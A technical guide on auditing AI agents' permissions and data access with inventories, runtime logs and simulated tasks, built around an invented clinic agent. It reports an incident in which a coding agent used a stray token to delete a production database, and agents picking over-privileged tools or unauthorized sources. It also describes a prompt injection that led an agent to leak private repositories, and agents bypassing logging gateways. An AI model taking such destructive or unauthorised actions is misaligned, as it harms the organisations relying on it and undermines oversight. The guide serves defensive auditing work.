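# Mapping the data access of deployed AI agents with runtime logs and simulated workloads

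## What it means to map an agent's data access

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls software tools to complete a task. Businesses connect agents to calendars, mailboxes, patient records and code repositories, and each connection gives the agent permissions. Mapping an agent's data access means finding out what data those permissions let it reach, what data it reaches while it works, and what data its work requires. The permissions usually allow much more access than the work requires. With a map, an organisation can remove the excess permissions without having to guess which ones are safe to remove.

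### How an agent reaches data

A language model by itself only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to access. The model receives definitions of the available tools and writes a structured request that names one of them and fills in its arguments. The program that hosts the model executes the request and returns the result to the model, which may then make another request based on it. A tool call is one such request, together with its arguments and result. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent has to search the user's email, retrieve some messages and write to storage.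 The model chooses which messages to open as it works, because the user never specified them.

An agent's reach depends on whose credential the hosting program presents, because the service that receives a tool call normally checks a credential before it answers. The agent may have its own service account, an identity with its own permissions that belongs to software rather than a person. This arrangement is the easiest to investigate because every entry under that account's name in a database's records should belong to the agent. Some agents instead share an account with other programs or with staff. Surapani and colleagues warn that downstream systems may then record only a generic key, so nobody can attribute a request to the agent.

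An agent can also inherit the permissions of the person who gave it the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with its user's access token. If the token is of the older, broad type, the assistant has roughly 40 tools at its disposal, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on all the repositories open to that user. Summarising the open issues of one repository requires only two read-only tools on that repository. On a personal computer, the inherited permissions can be even less precise, because agents there rely on the operating system's permission model. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that this model was not designed for fine-grained control.

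In this invented example, a clinic's booking agent makes, moves and cancels appointments for patients who write in. All the numbers are invented too. The agent handles 300 tasks a day under a single service account, which has 50 permission units. A permission unit is one operation on one class of data, such as "read insurance details". Parkinson and colleagues define a permission in much the same way, as an operation paired with a resource.

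How finely the clinic draws these units affects what it can find out. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes an airline whose human reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. The airline may still want to stop him from printing the list of everyone with a reservation, even though both operations use the same data. The clinic should likewise treat looking up a named patient's appointments and listing all patients' appointments as separate units. A single inventory line for "calendar" would hide the listing operation, which is the more dangerous of the two.

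### Granted, used and needed access

An agent's access can be treated as three sets of permission units. Granted access, G, contains every unit the agent could exercise, however it obtained the permission. For the clinic's agent, G has 50 members. Used access, U, contains the units the agent has been observed to exercise, in service or in simulation. The observation window is the period or number of tasks over which that use was recorded. Needed access, N, contains the units the agent must have to complete its approved tasks.

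Needed access can also be defined per task. N(t) is the set of units that task t needs, and U(t) is the set of units the agent exercised during it. N is the union of N(t) over all approved tasks and is usually larger than any single N(t). A fourth set, K, contains the grants the investigator knows about, which should equal G but often does not.

The investigator is looking for differences between these sets. In the table, a minus sign between two sets means the units in the first that are not in the second.

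| Region | Contents | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Unused access | G − U | The account can export the full patient list, and nobody has seen the agent do it |
| Unneeded use | U(t) − N(t), for some task t | The agent opens a patient's insurance details in order to move an appointment by a day |
| Needed but not granted | N − G | Some patients need an interpreter, and the agent has no permission to read the interpreters' calendar |
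| Used without any known grant | U − K | The log contains reads of laboratory results, which appear on nobody's list of the agent's permissions |

Permissions that an agent holds but does not use are candidates for removal. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows held more privilege than they needed. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from Cloudflare, which sells access controls, would have software suggest revoking any grant that has gone unused across many successful runs. A person would make the decision, because an unused permission may be needed for a rare recovery path. At the clinic, for example, the permission to cancel a whole day's appointments might go unused until a doctor falls ill.

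Unneeded use is harder to detect, because a log entry shows that the agent read something but not whether the task needed it. The behaviour is common enough to look for. In tests that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a less privileged one would have been enough. If no approved task ever requires insurance details, the clinic can remove the unit from the account. But if registering a new patient requires them, removing the unit breaks registration, so the clinic has to allow access only for that kind of task or change what the tool returns.

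When an agent lacks a permission it needs, its requests are refused and its tasks fail. Too little access can also be unsafe. In *GapLeak* (2026), which tested three agent frameworks and six models, missing information was the main reason agents used unauthorized sources and disclosed what they found. Refusals alone are weak evidence that an agent needs a permission, because, as Silverlock notes, an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. An investigator should also check whether the refusal made legitimate work fail.

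If the log shows the agent using a unit that K lacks, the investigator's inventory is missing a route into the data, because by definition the agent cannot use a unit outside G. The missing route could be a key in a configuration file, a permission inherited from a user, or a service that never checks credentials. With a shared account, the entry may instead come from a different program. Surapani and colleagues describe a further cause, which they call tool-set drift. An agent that an organisation approved to read a calendar later gains a tool for email or files, and its reach expands although nobody has released new code.

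### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

The principle of least privilege is the standard for judging these regions. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", so in the notation above, G should equal N. Their main reason was that a small set of privileges limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know". They treated violations as warning signs rather than breaches of an absolute rule, so someone should review each one and establish whether it matters. It is sensible to treat an agent's surplus permissions the same way.

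An attacker can also cause the damage, without any error originating with the agent. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction, planted in a public repository, led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent's task didn't require access to the private repositories, so a token restricted to the public one would have stopped the attack.

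With ordinary software, an analyst can often work out N by reading the program. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app, which does a fixed set of things. Its developer selects permissions from a list, and anyone with the code can check why the app needs each permission and whether its stated function justifies it. An agent has no equivalent code to check. The language model, in their phrase, "represents all possible programs at once", and an instruction given in ordinary language while the system is running selects among them. If a user tells an agent to comment on an issue in a project tracker, the agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent only needs to read it.

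*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that each add-on skill, like a phone app, should declare the permissions it requires before a user approves it. These declarations would help with the inventory and limit what a skill can reach, but the limit would have to cover everything the skill might be asked to do, and a given task may need only a fraction of that.

There is some disagreement about whether agents make least privilege harder or easier. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that they make it easier. In its account, organisations settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute a permission set when someone assigns the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research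 Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for giving agents the minimum permissions for the current task and adjusting them as the task evolves. Christodorescu and colleagues are more doubtful, because people often leave their requests underspecified, and the material that might fill the gaps, such as a web page or an incoming email, may come from an attacker.

Both positions seem right for different requests. "Move my appointment to Thursday" implies a short and fairly obvious list of permissions, while "Sort out my visits before the operation" does not. A person or program setting permissions by task still needs information about what each kind of task requires, and few organisations have that information about their agents until someone has watched them work.

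### Why the map needs both logs and simulated tasks

Nobody can read an agent's data access from its code, so an investigator has to observe the agent through runtime logs or simulated workloads. A runtime log records, while the agent works, its tool calls and the data they touched. A simulated workload is a set of test tasks that the investigator gives the agent, using synthetic data, to see what it tries to access.

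The log has the advantage of recording real tasks. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) lists activity logging among the measures that would let outsiders see how an agent behaves in service. It explains that tests before release are no substitute, because the organisation that deploys an agent may connect it to tools and services that its developer never tested. For the same reason, the clinic can learn little about its own agent from a simulation unless the simulation uses the live system's tools, instructions and permissions.

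However, a log does not cover situations that have not come up. Suppose that one request in 10,000 at the clinic leads the agent to a permission unit it otherwise never uses. The agent handles 9,000 tasks in 30 days. If such requests arrive independently, the chance that a 30-day log contains none of them is 0.9999 to the power of 9,000, or about 41%. A longer log would reduce that chance, but it would help much less with access that ordinary work never uses. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people do not notice unwanted access paths during normal use, because normal use does not usually include attempts to exercise them. A year may pass before a patient asks for a relative's appointments or a message arrives with a hidden instruction in it, but an investigator can write both cases into a simulation in an afternoon.

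One run of each case is not enough, because an agent may take a different path the next time. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times on each of six models and compared the 1,140 records of tool calls. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences came from the models. Pairs of runs on the same task scored 0.87 on average, where 1 means the same tools in the same order. The arguments passed to those tools matched less well, at 0.69.

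| Kind of task | Same tools, same order | Same arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| All 19 tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 |

For data access, the arguments matter as much as the tools, since a search's argument determines whose records come back. The figures need some caution because they come from a single-author preprint on models that have since been replaced, with only four tasks in each of the two categories shown. The argument score also counts "Alice" and "alice" as a mismatch even when both retrieve the same record, so it probably overstates how much the data varied. Despite these limitations, it is still worth repeating each simulated task several times and recording the arguments as well as the tool names.

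Simulation covers only the tasks somebody thought to write. Comparing its results with the log helps expose the gaps. If the clinic's log contains a permission unit that the agent never exercised in simulation, the test set probably lacks some kind of request that real patients make, or repeats it too few times. If the agent exercises a unit only in simulation, the investigator has to ask whether the observation window was too short or the test case too far-fetched.

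## Listing everything the agent can reach

Neither a log nor a simulation shows what an agent could have done but didn't. For that, the investigator needs an inventory of the agent's permissions, the set K, which should come as close as possible to G. The inventory has six steps:

1. Find the agent and the person responsible for it.
2. List every identity the agent can act under, with the credentials for each.
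3. Work out what those credentials allow in practice, including permissions inherited from groups.
4. List the agent's tools and what the account behind each tool can read or change.
5. Label the data by sensitivity.
6. Write the result as permission units.

### The agent, its owner and its credentials

An organisation may not know how many agents it runs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes experimental work to extend SCIM, a protocol for managing staff accounts across a company's systems, to agents. If there is no central register, an investigator can look for agents in the company directory's service accounts, the invoices from model providers and the applications that staff have connected to their mailboxes.

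Each agent also needs an owner who can explain what it is for. Microsoft, which sells identity-management software, recommends recording a named owner and a written purpose for every agent, and giving each one an identity that nothing else uses. If an agent has no owner, nobody can confirm that it no longer needs a permission. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes "orphaned" agent identities, which stay active after their project ends. It also notes that access reviews rely on managers and employees to confirm what access a person needs. That procedure doesn't work for agents, so their permissions may go unreviewed.

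The agent's configuration lists some of its credentials. The investigator also has to search everywhere the agent can read, including settings files, environment variables and code repositories, because an agent that can run commands can use any key it finds there.

This happened at PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026 and identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding assistant, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a problem. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove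 custom domains. He said he had no idea it could also delete volumes.

Railway, the hosting company, recovered the data. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token covered everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens for a single workspace and for a single environment within a project, although a commentary published by O'Reilly suggests that nobody can limit the scope of Railway's tokens.

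Crane's complaint is still partly valid. These narrower tokens limit which resources a holder can reach, but the documentation doesn't describe a dashboard token that limits the holder to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. Even a token for the production environment alone might have let its holder delete the production database. An inventory entry that read "Railway token, for custom domains" would therefore have recorded why someone created the token but not what it could do.

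*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit that also found stray credentials, at a healthcare technology company. The audit, on 11 March 2026, covered the nine virtual machines that ran the company's agents and produced four high-severity findings on three of them. One machine had 12 keys in a start-up file, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service, and another had a key for the same Amazon service. On two machines, any process could read the file that stored the agent's credentials.

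The company fixed all four problems the same day by removing the keys from the start-up files and restricting access to the credential files. Four medium-severity findings about settings files across the agents' workspaces remained open. The other six machines had nothing above low severity. Maiti doesn't list replacing the exposed keys among the fixes, and he says the company saved backups when it removed them. An investigator would want to check both points, because a copied key works until someone revokes it.

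Maiti was reporting on his own deployment, and the auditor was an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines. He acknowledges that this access makes it the most valuable target in the fleet, so it belongs in the inventory too. The company is also moving its keys into separate proxy programs, which will attach them to the agents' requests. The agents won't hold the keys themselves, but the inventory will still have to cover what the proxies let them do.

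### Effective permissions

A credential's effective permissions are the operations that a service allows the holder to carry out after applying all its rules. Those rules may be in several places. An account can have its own permissions and gain others from a group, which may in turn belong to a larger group. Permission to read a folder often extends to everything inside it. Some rules deny access, and in many systems a denial overrides a grant.

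At the clinic, this explains the reads of laboratory results that nobody had listed. The booking agent's service account belongs to a group for reception staff. Someone once added that group to a larger one whose members can read the results. The account's settings page shows only "reception staff", so the investigator has to follow the memberships upwards to find the permission. If the rules are too complicated to work out by reading them, the investigator can check access by sending a harmless test request with the agent's credential.

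A permission may also cover far more resources than the person who set up the agent had in mind. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found this in the starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS). When a developer launched an agent, the toolkit could automatically create its role, which is the set of permissions the agent has while it runs. Many of those permissions applied to every resource of a given type in the AWS account. The default role allowed an agent to:

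- read and alter other agents' memories;
- download the software images of other agents and of unrelated programs;
- run code through any of the account's code interpreters;
- start any other agent.

Unit 42 demonstrated the problem on its own agents and reported no attacks on customers. It notified AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

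AWS's *Runtime Permissions* page now recommends a different tool for new projects and advises developers to restrict a production role to named models and the agent's own image repository. The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* is narrower than the one Unit 42 examined and includes no access to other agents' memories, but it still covers every image repository in the same account and region. An organisation that copies the sample should list all those repositories as reachable by its agent.

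Code interpreters in AgentCore have their own roles, so an agent that runs code through one acts with the interpreter's permissions, which may exceed the agent's. Whoever builds the inventory therefore has to check whether each permission lets the agent act as another identity.

The investigator can do this by repeating the search until it turns up nothing new. Let C₀ be the identities the operator gave the agent, P(C) the effective permissions of a set of identities C, and R(P) the further identities that those permissions let the agent use. Each pass adds the new identities:

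Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ R(P(Cₙ))

When a pass adds nothing, P(Cₙ) is the best available estimate of G. At PocketOS, the first pass would have found the token through the agent's permission to read files, and the token would have led to everything in the company's Railway account. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a similar analysis for organisations with several agents, whose permissions may combine across departments even if each agent's permissions look reasonable on their own.

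The inventory should also record who can give the agent instructions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a company agent that works under the company's credentials, so an employee with no access to a code repository can ask the agent to fetch material from it. The clinic's exposure is wider because any patient can send text to an agent whose account can read laboratory results.

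### Why the configuration page understates reach

A configuration page usually lists an agent's tools by name and description. The clinic's page lists a tool called "look up appointment". The tool runs on an account that can read the whole patient database, and the database checks only that account's permissions, although the tool's name suggests that the agent can see just one appointment at a time.

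How much of the database the agent can read depends on the tool's code. If the tool always runs the same query for one patient's appointments, the agent should receive only those appointments. If the tool accepts a query written by the model, the agent can read anything the database account can read.

*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap in programs that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is the program that carries out the tool calls. When it runs on a user's own computer, it typically has all of the user's file permissions, whatever the tool's description says. The user may have to approve each call, but approval doesn't restrict the server's access.

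For each tool t, they compare two sets. Reach(t) contains everything the tool could read or write if an attacker influenced its arguments. B(t) contains what the tool's description and deployment justify. They look for tools whose Reach(t) includes something outside B(t). For example, one tool in Anthropic's server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code, accepted files from outside the repository it was supposed to work on.

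Of the 4,806 servers the researchers classified, 787 (16.4%) had file-system capabilities but a different main function. This is only a rough warning sign, since many servers have good reason to save files. The researchers then ran selected tools, usually after placing a fake credential outside the tool's proper scope to see whether the response included it. They confirmed 150 vulnerable instances. The boundary B(t) is partly a matter of judgement, because a language model drafted it from each tool's description and settings.

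Tool descriptions can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared descriptions with code for 17,030 tools and found a mismatch in 9.93% of them. About 35% of servers had at least one such tool. An investigator who copies descriptions into the inventory will copy their errors, although a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that a tool can reach more than its description says.

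Reading the tool's code is better, but it can also fail. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested an auditing program on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The program's code scan flagged both servers written in Python but missed all seven in JavaScript, a language it couldn't analyse. When the program ran the servers in an isolated container and monitored their behaviour, it flagged all nine. However, the test included no harmless servers for comparison, and five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score despite having different flaws, so the monitor may have been reacting to something that ordinary servers also do.

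The safest rule is to list everything the account behind a tool can do. The investigator should shorten the list only after someone has read the tool's code and tested it. Each entry should say whether the tool offers the operation or only the account allows it, because removing access may mean changing only the tool or only the account. The list should include any tools left over from development.

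Entries also need a date because a server's permissions can change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that servers request more permissions as they gain features but keep them after those features are removed.

### Sensitivity and the choice of unit

The investigator next labels the data by the harm its disclosure could cause. The clinic uses three labels: ordinary, personal and health. The label should depend on what the data reveals, not on the table's name. An appointment with a cancer specialist suggests a diagnosis, and a free-text notes field may contain anything a receptionist has typed. Credentials need the strictest treatment because reading one can let the agent reach more data.

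Some data becomes more sensitive when combined. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate information across all four. An investigator who labels each source separately should therefore also consider what someone could learn by joining them.

The final step is to write the permissions as units, after deciding how finely to divide them. The main options are one unit per tool, table, field or record.

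Counting by tool is quickest, because the configuration already lists the tools. But it hides the accounts the tools use, and a single tool may perform several operations. Counting by table solves part of this problem and often matches the permissions an administrator can change. *MCP-38* describes a tool for Salesforce, a customer database, that can retrieve any record although it needs only one type, the sales opportunity. An inventory by table would show that excess access, which an inventory by tool would miss because it would list only "Salesforce".

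A table can still mix harmless and sensitive data, such as a patient's phone number and their diagnosis, which is the reason to count by field. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 218 applications that connect to users' accounts through OAuth, a standard for granting access without sharing a password, and found that many needed only specific information from the data they received. Counting by record also shows whose data the agent can reach, which matters most to a patient after a leak.

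But finer units soon become unmanageable. Suppose the clinic's database has 12 tables with 15 fields each, and the account can read and change every field. Counting by field gives 360 units, two for each field. If the clinic has 20,000 patients, counting by record turns "read a patient's appointments" alone into 20,000 units, and the number changes whenever someone registers.

An OAuth scope is a label on an access token that specifies what its holder may do. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Google's catalogue, which covers 517 programming interfaces, sometimes lists several scopes for one operation, and any one of them is enough. An agent may therefore still be able to perform an operation after an administrator has removed a scope that allowed it. The investigator should list the operations that an agent's scopes permit, not just the scopes, and record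 every scope that permits each operation.

For most agents, a sensible compromise is to list tables, give the more sensitive fields their own entries, and separate operations on one patient's records from those that cover all patients. Individual records are better left to the runtime log, which can show which patients' data the agent opened.

Here are six of the clinic's 50 units on this basis, as invented as the rest of the example:

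| Permission unit | Sensitivity | Source of the permission | Tool that offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one named patient's appointments | Health | Service account | "Look up appointment" |
| List all patients' appointments | Health | Service account | None |
| Change one patient's appointment | Health | Service account | "Move appointment" |
| Read one patient's insurance details | Personal | Service account | "Check insurance" |
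| Export the full patient list | Personal | Service account | None |
| Read laboratory results | Health | Inherited from a group | "Find patient", whose description mentions only contact details |

Someone who read only the configuration page would have found three of these six units. They would have missed the laboratory results and both units that cover every patient at once.

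## Recording what the agent reads while it works

The inventory lists what the clinic's agent could read. To learn what the agent actually reads, the clinic records its work for 30 days, during which the agent handles 9,000 tasks. The clinic first has to decide where to record, because each read passes through several programs and no single program has all the information about it.

### Four places to record access

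Suppose a patient asks to move an appointment. The model requests the "find patient" tool, and the agent framework (the software that hosts the model) runs it. The tool queries the database, which returns some rows. The clinic could record this read in the framework, in a gateway that tool calls pass through, in the database, or in the operating system of the machine that runs the agent.

| Place | What it captures | What it misses | Main costs |
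|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The task, the tool, its arguments and its response | Data the tool read but didn't return, and access outside the framework | Separate set-up for each framework |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it | Calls that go around it, and often the task behind a call | A short delay on each call, and another program to maintain |
| Database or cloud service | The account, the operation and the data | The task and the person the read was for | Storage, and sometimes a charge |
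| Operating system | Local files, processes and network connections | Rows in a remote database, and the reason for a read | Administrator access to the machine, and many low-level events to sort |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, reports that most logging tools work inside the agent's framework. Details of the task are easiest to obtain there, but a framework log can cover only the events that the framework's maker chose to expose.

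A gateway can serve agents built on different frameworks. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Aegis, which works with 14 frameworks and checks each call before it runs. Aegis records the tool, its full arguments, its output, the time and the decision to allow or block the call. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users are unlikely to notice, since a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. However, an agent can bypass a gateway. If it finds a key in a file, as happened at PocketOS, and uses it from the command line, the gateway records nothing.

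The database's own log is the best evidence of which data a tool read, but it may not be switched on. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says that logs of reads and writes of users' data are off by default for every service except some parts of BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Logs of administrative changes are always on, so a company could have a complete record of who changed an agent's permissions without any record of what the agent read. Cloudaware, a vendor of cloud-management software, says the data access logs are off by default because of their size, and Datadog's *Cloud Audit Logging should be configured to track admin activity* warns that switching them on may cost extra.

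Two more of Google's settings can leave gaps in the logs. Google's own MCP servers write data-access logs only if an administrator turns those logs on. An administrator can also exempt an account from logging across the whole organisation, and a project's settings can't cancel that exemption, so the investigator has to check the settings at both levels. Other clouds and databases have their own defaults. The clinic should check all these settings before the 30 days begin, because turning a log on later won't recover earlier reads.

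Operating-system monitoring is most useful for agents that work with local files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* used eBPF, a Linux feature for observing activity in the system's core, to check whether attacks on agents had succeeded. An eBPF monitor attaches to one process, so it can miss other processes the agent starts. It can also miss the containers (isolated environments) in which some agents run their tools, because a different program launches them. The researchers had to add filters to cover both.

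The clinic's database is on another server, so an operating-system monitor would show a connection to the database but not the rows it returned. The framework and database logs together are the better choice. The clinic could add a gateway if it later runs agents on several frameworks.

### Joining the logs

Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls a database. The log records the call but not the query or the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct what happened.

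The clinic would have the same problem with its framework log alone. That log records that "find patient" ran successfully during a request to move an appointment. The database log records that the booking agent's account read one set of contact details and four laboratory results at about the same time. The investigator has to join the two entries to see that moving an appointment led the agent's account to read laboratory results.

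The most reliable way to join them is to pass an identifier along with the request:

1. The framework gives each task an identifier and each tool call another.
2. The tool attaches the call's identifier to its database query, for example as a comment.
3. The database log stores the query with that comment.
4. The investigator matches the identifiers.

Some databases log the query but not the number of rows returned, so the tool has to count them. The tool may also read four laboratory results but pass only a phone number to the model. This discloses less to the model, but the account has still used its permission to read the results, so the unit belongs in used access.

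If a tool can't attach an identifier, the investigator has to match entries by account and time. Suppose the clinic's agent makes five tool calls per task, or 1,500 in a ten-hour day, an average of one every 24 seconds. If the two systems' clocks may differ by up to five seconds, a database entry could belong to any call in a ten-second window. If calls arrive at random, the chance that the window contains at least one other call is 1 − e^(−10/24), or about 34%. Real requests tend to come in bursts, which would make matching harder.

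Timing is an even poorer guide when an agent saves data in one session and reads it in another. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) studied 45 sessions of a coding agent on one developer's computer and found 24 pairs in which the later session read a file that the earlier one had changed. A rule that linked two sessions if the later one started within ten minutes of the earlier one ending found only six of those pairs. The median gap between writing a file and reading it was 8.8 days.

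The joined log should also show whether each request succeeded. Khan and Kumar K S found that 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file, or 1.1%, never succeeded. A log of requests alone would have shown those 40 as edits. Likewise, a refused read doesn't count as access the agent used, but a record of the refusal is worth keeping because it may point to a permission the agent needs.

### What each record should contain

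Here is one joined record from the clinic, as invented as the rest of the example:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Day 17, 09:14:07 | Both logs |
| Task | Number 4807, move an appointment | Framework |
| Agent version | 2.3 | Framework |
| Acting identity | The booking agent's service account | Database |
| User served | Patient 7f3a, a code that replaces the name | Framework |
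| Tool | "Find patient" | Framework |
| Arguments | Patient 7f3a | Framework |
| Outcome | Succeeded | Framework |
| Data returned | Contact details, 1 record; laboratory results, 4 records | Database |
| Permission relied on | Read one patient's contact details (service account); read laboratory results (inherited from a group) | Inventory |

The version matters because an update during the 30 days could change what the agent reads. The record count shows whether the agent read one patient's details or everybody's. Logging which user the agent was serving lets an investigator check whether the data belonged to the patient who wrote in.

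In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) also propose recording any approval behind an action and how many times the agent had used that approval. They cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program couldn't check rules that depended on earlier events, such as a requirement to obtain approval before deleting a file. It could only flag risky types of action.

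OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, gives some of the fields standard names. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the data source and the model. The messages exchanged with the model are not recorded by default. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, these messages include the names and arguments of tool calls, so an organisation that relies on the messages for those details won't have them unless it turns this recording on. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, explains that recording content is opt-in because it routinely contains personal data.

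The conventions are also still changing. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry classed its conventions for agents as in development. Additions in recent releases include details of tool calls in version 1.38, MCP in 1.39 and document retrieval in 1.40, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry advises that existing software built for version 1.36 or earlier keep producing the old format unless someone opts in to the new one. An investigator should therefore check which version produced a log before treating a missing field as evidence that nothing happened. The clinic should expect to add its own fields for data classes, record counts and permissions.

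Existing tools are most likely to lack records of permissions and the agent's reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that agent logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer systems record the permissions governing an action. Their text describes three systems that keep such information. They explain that software can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to deliberately attach the permission to it. They also warn that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that the original log left out.

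The clinic can partly get around this by looking up each read in its inventory. But the inventory has to show the permissions as they were at the time of the read, because an administrator may have changed them since. If two permissions allow the same read, the lookup can't show which one the database used, so the record should list both.

Nian and colleagues allow three results when someone tests a rule against a log: comply, violate or undecidable. If a field the rule requires is missing from every relevant record, the result is undecidable, however many records the log contains. Suppose the clinic decides that its agent may read insurance details only when it registers a new patient. If its records didn't include the type of task, the clinic couldn't tell whether the agent had followed that rule in any of the 9,000 tasks.

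### How Elastic recorded its coding agents

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a framework log on a much larger scale. Elastic sells the software it used to store and search the log. It had given hundreds of developers coding agents and then realised it had no record of what the agents did, so it built a log for Cursor, the coding assistant involved in the PocketOS incident. Cursor can run an outside program at set points called hooks, such as before a shell command or after a file edit.

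At each hook, a script of about 280 lines receives a description of the event, adds the user and the machine, and writes one line to a local file. Software already on Elastic's machines sends those lines to a central store. The first version kept most of the information in a nested copy of Cursor's original message, whose layout varied by event. Elastic found this very hard to search, so it moved the tool, command, file path and MCP server into separate fields.

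Cursor pauses at some hooks until the script responds. The script approves the action before it writes anything. Elastic chose this order so that a logging fault wouldn't stop a developer's work, but it means the log can lose events without anyone noticing. Installation also caused gaps. Cursor ignored the script without warning if its path contained a space, and it loaded the hook settings only at startup. Elastic's deployment tool reported success on machines that recorded nothing until somebody restarted Cursor.

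In the two months after the rollout in May, the system logged over 13 million tool-call events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. The number of separate tool calls must be lower, because one shell command can trigger a hook before it runs and another afterwards. Elastic could use the log to find out:

- which agents had read files that often hold passwords or keys;
- which shell commands agents had run on a particular machine;
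- which commands had downloaded a program and run it immediately;
- which MCP servers agents were using, and for how many people.

File reads outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one, although Elastic's staff had expected commands to be more common. The agents used more than 300 MCP servers, and 86% of those had only one or two users. Until then, Elastic had listed only the servers that people remembered to mention.

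Agents also routinely read settings files that may contain credentials, so Elastic looks for departures from a machine's usual rate instead of raising an alarm for every read. If a machine normally has about four such reads a day, 20 reads in an hour of files outside the current project would deserve attention.

Elastic says it doesn't log file contents, prompts or the model's responses. For a coding agent, a file's path often identifies the data well enough. The clinic needs more detail, because a record of a call to its database server would not show which patients' data the server returned.

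### Shared accounts and missing events

Elastic's agents run under the developers' own accounts, so ordinary security software can't tell an agent's command from one a developer typed. The hooks make this distinction possible on the laptop, but a remote database may still record only the developer's name. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports a survey by Delinea, which sells access controls. Only 36% of the IT staff surveyed said they could always identify who had authorised an AI tool's access to sensitive data.

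Even if an agent has its own account, the account doesn't identify the person the agent was working for, so the record needs to identify both. In the clinic's database log, all 9,000 tasks appear under the same service account, and the framework has to supply the patient's identity for each one.

Organisations also tend to overestimate what their logs cover. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both figures are self-reported, and the article's only outside commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, a security vendor. The 49% figure is probably the better guide because it comes from the more specific question.

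The simplest way to look for missing events is to make the agent do something harmless and check that it appears in each log. Elastic did this by asking Cursor's command-line version to say hello and then reading the last line of the log file.

Comparing totals is another useful check. At five calls per task, the clinic's framework log should contain about 45,000 tool calls after 30 days. If the database log contains queries with no matching call, either another program is using the account or the agent can reach the data without going through the framework. Elastic also treats it as a warning sign when an active machine sends no events.

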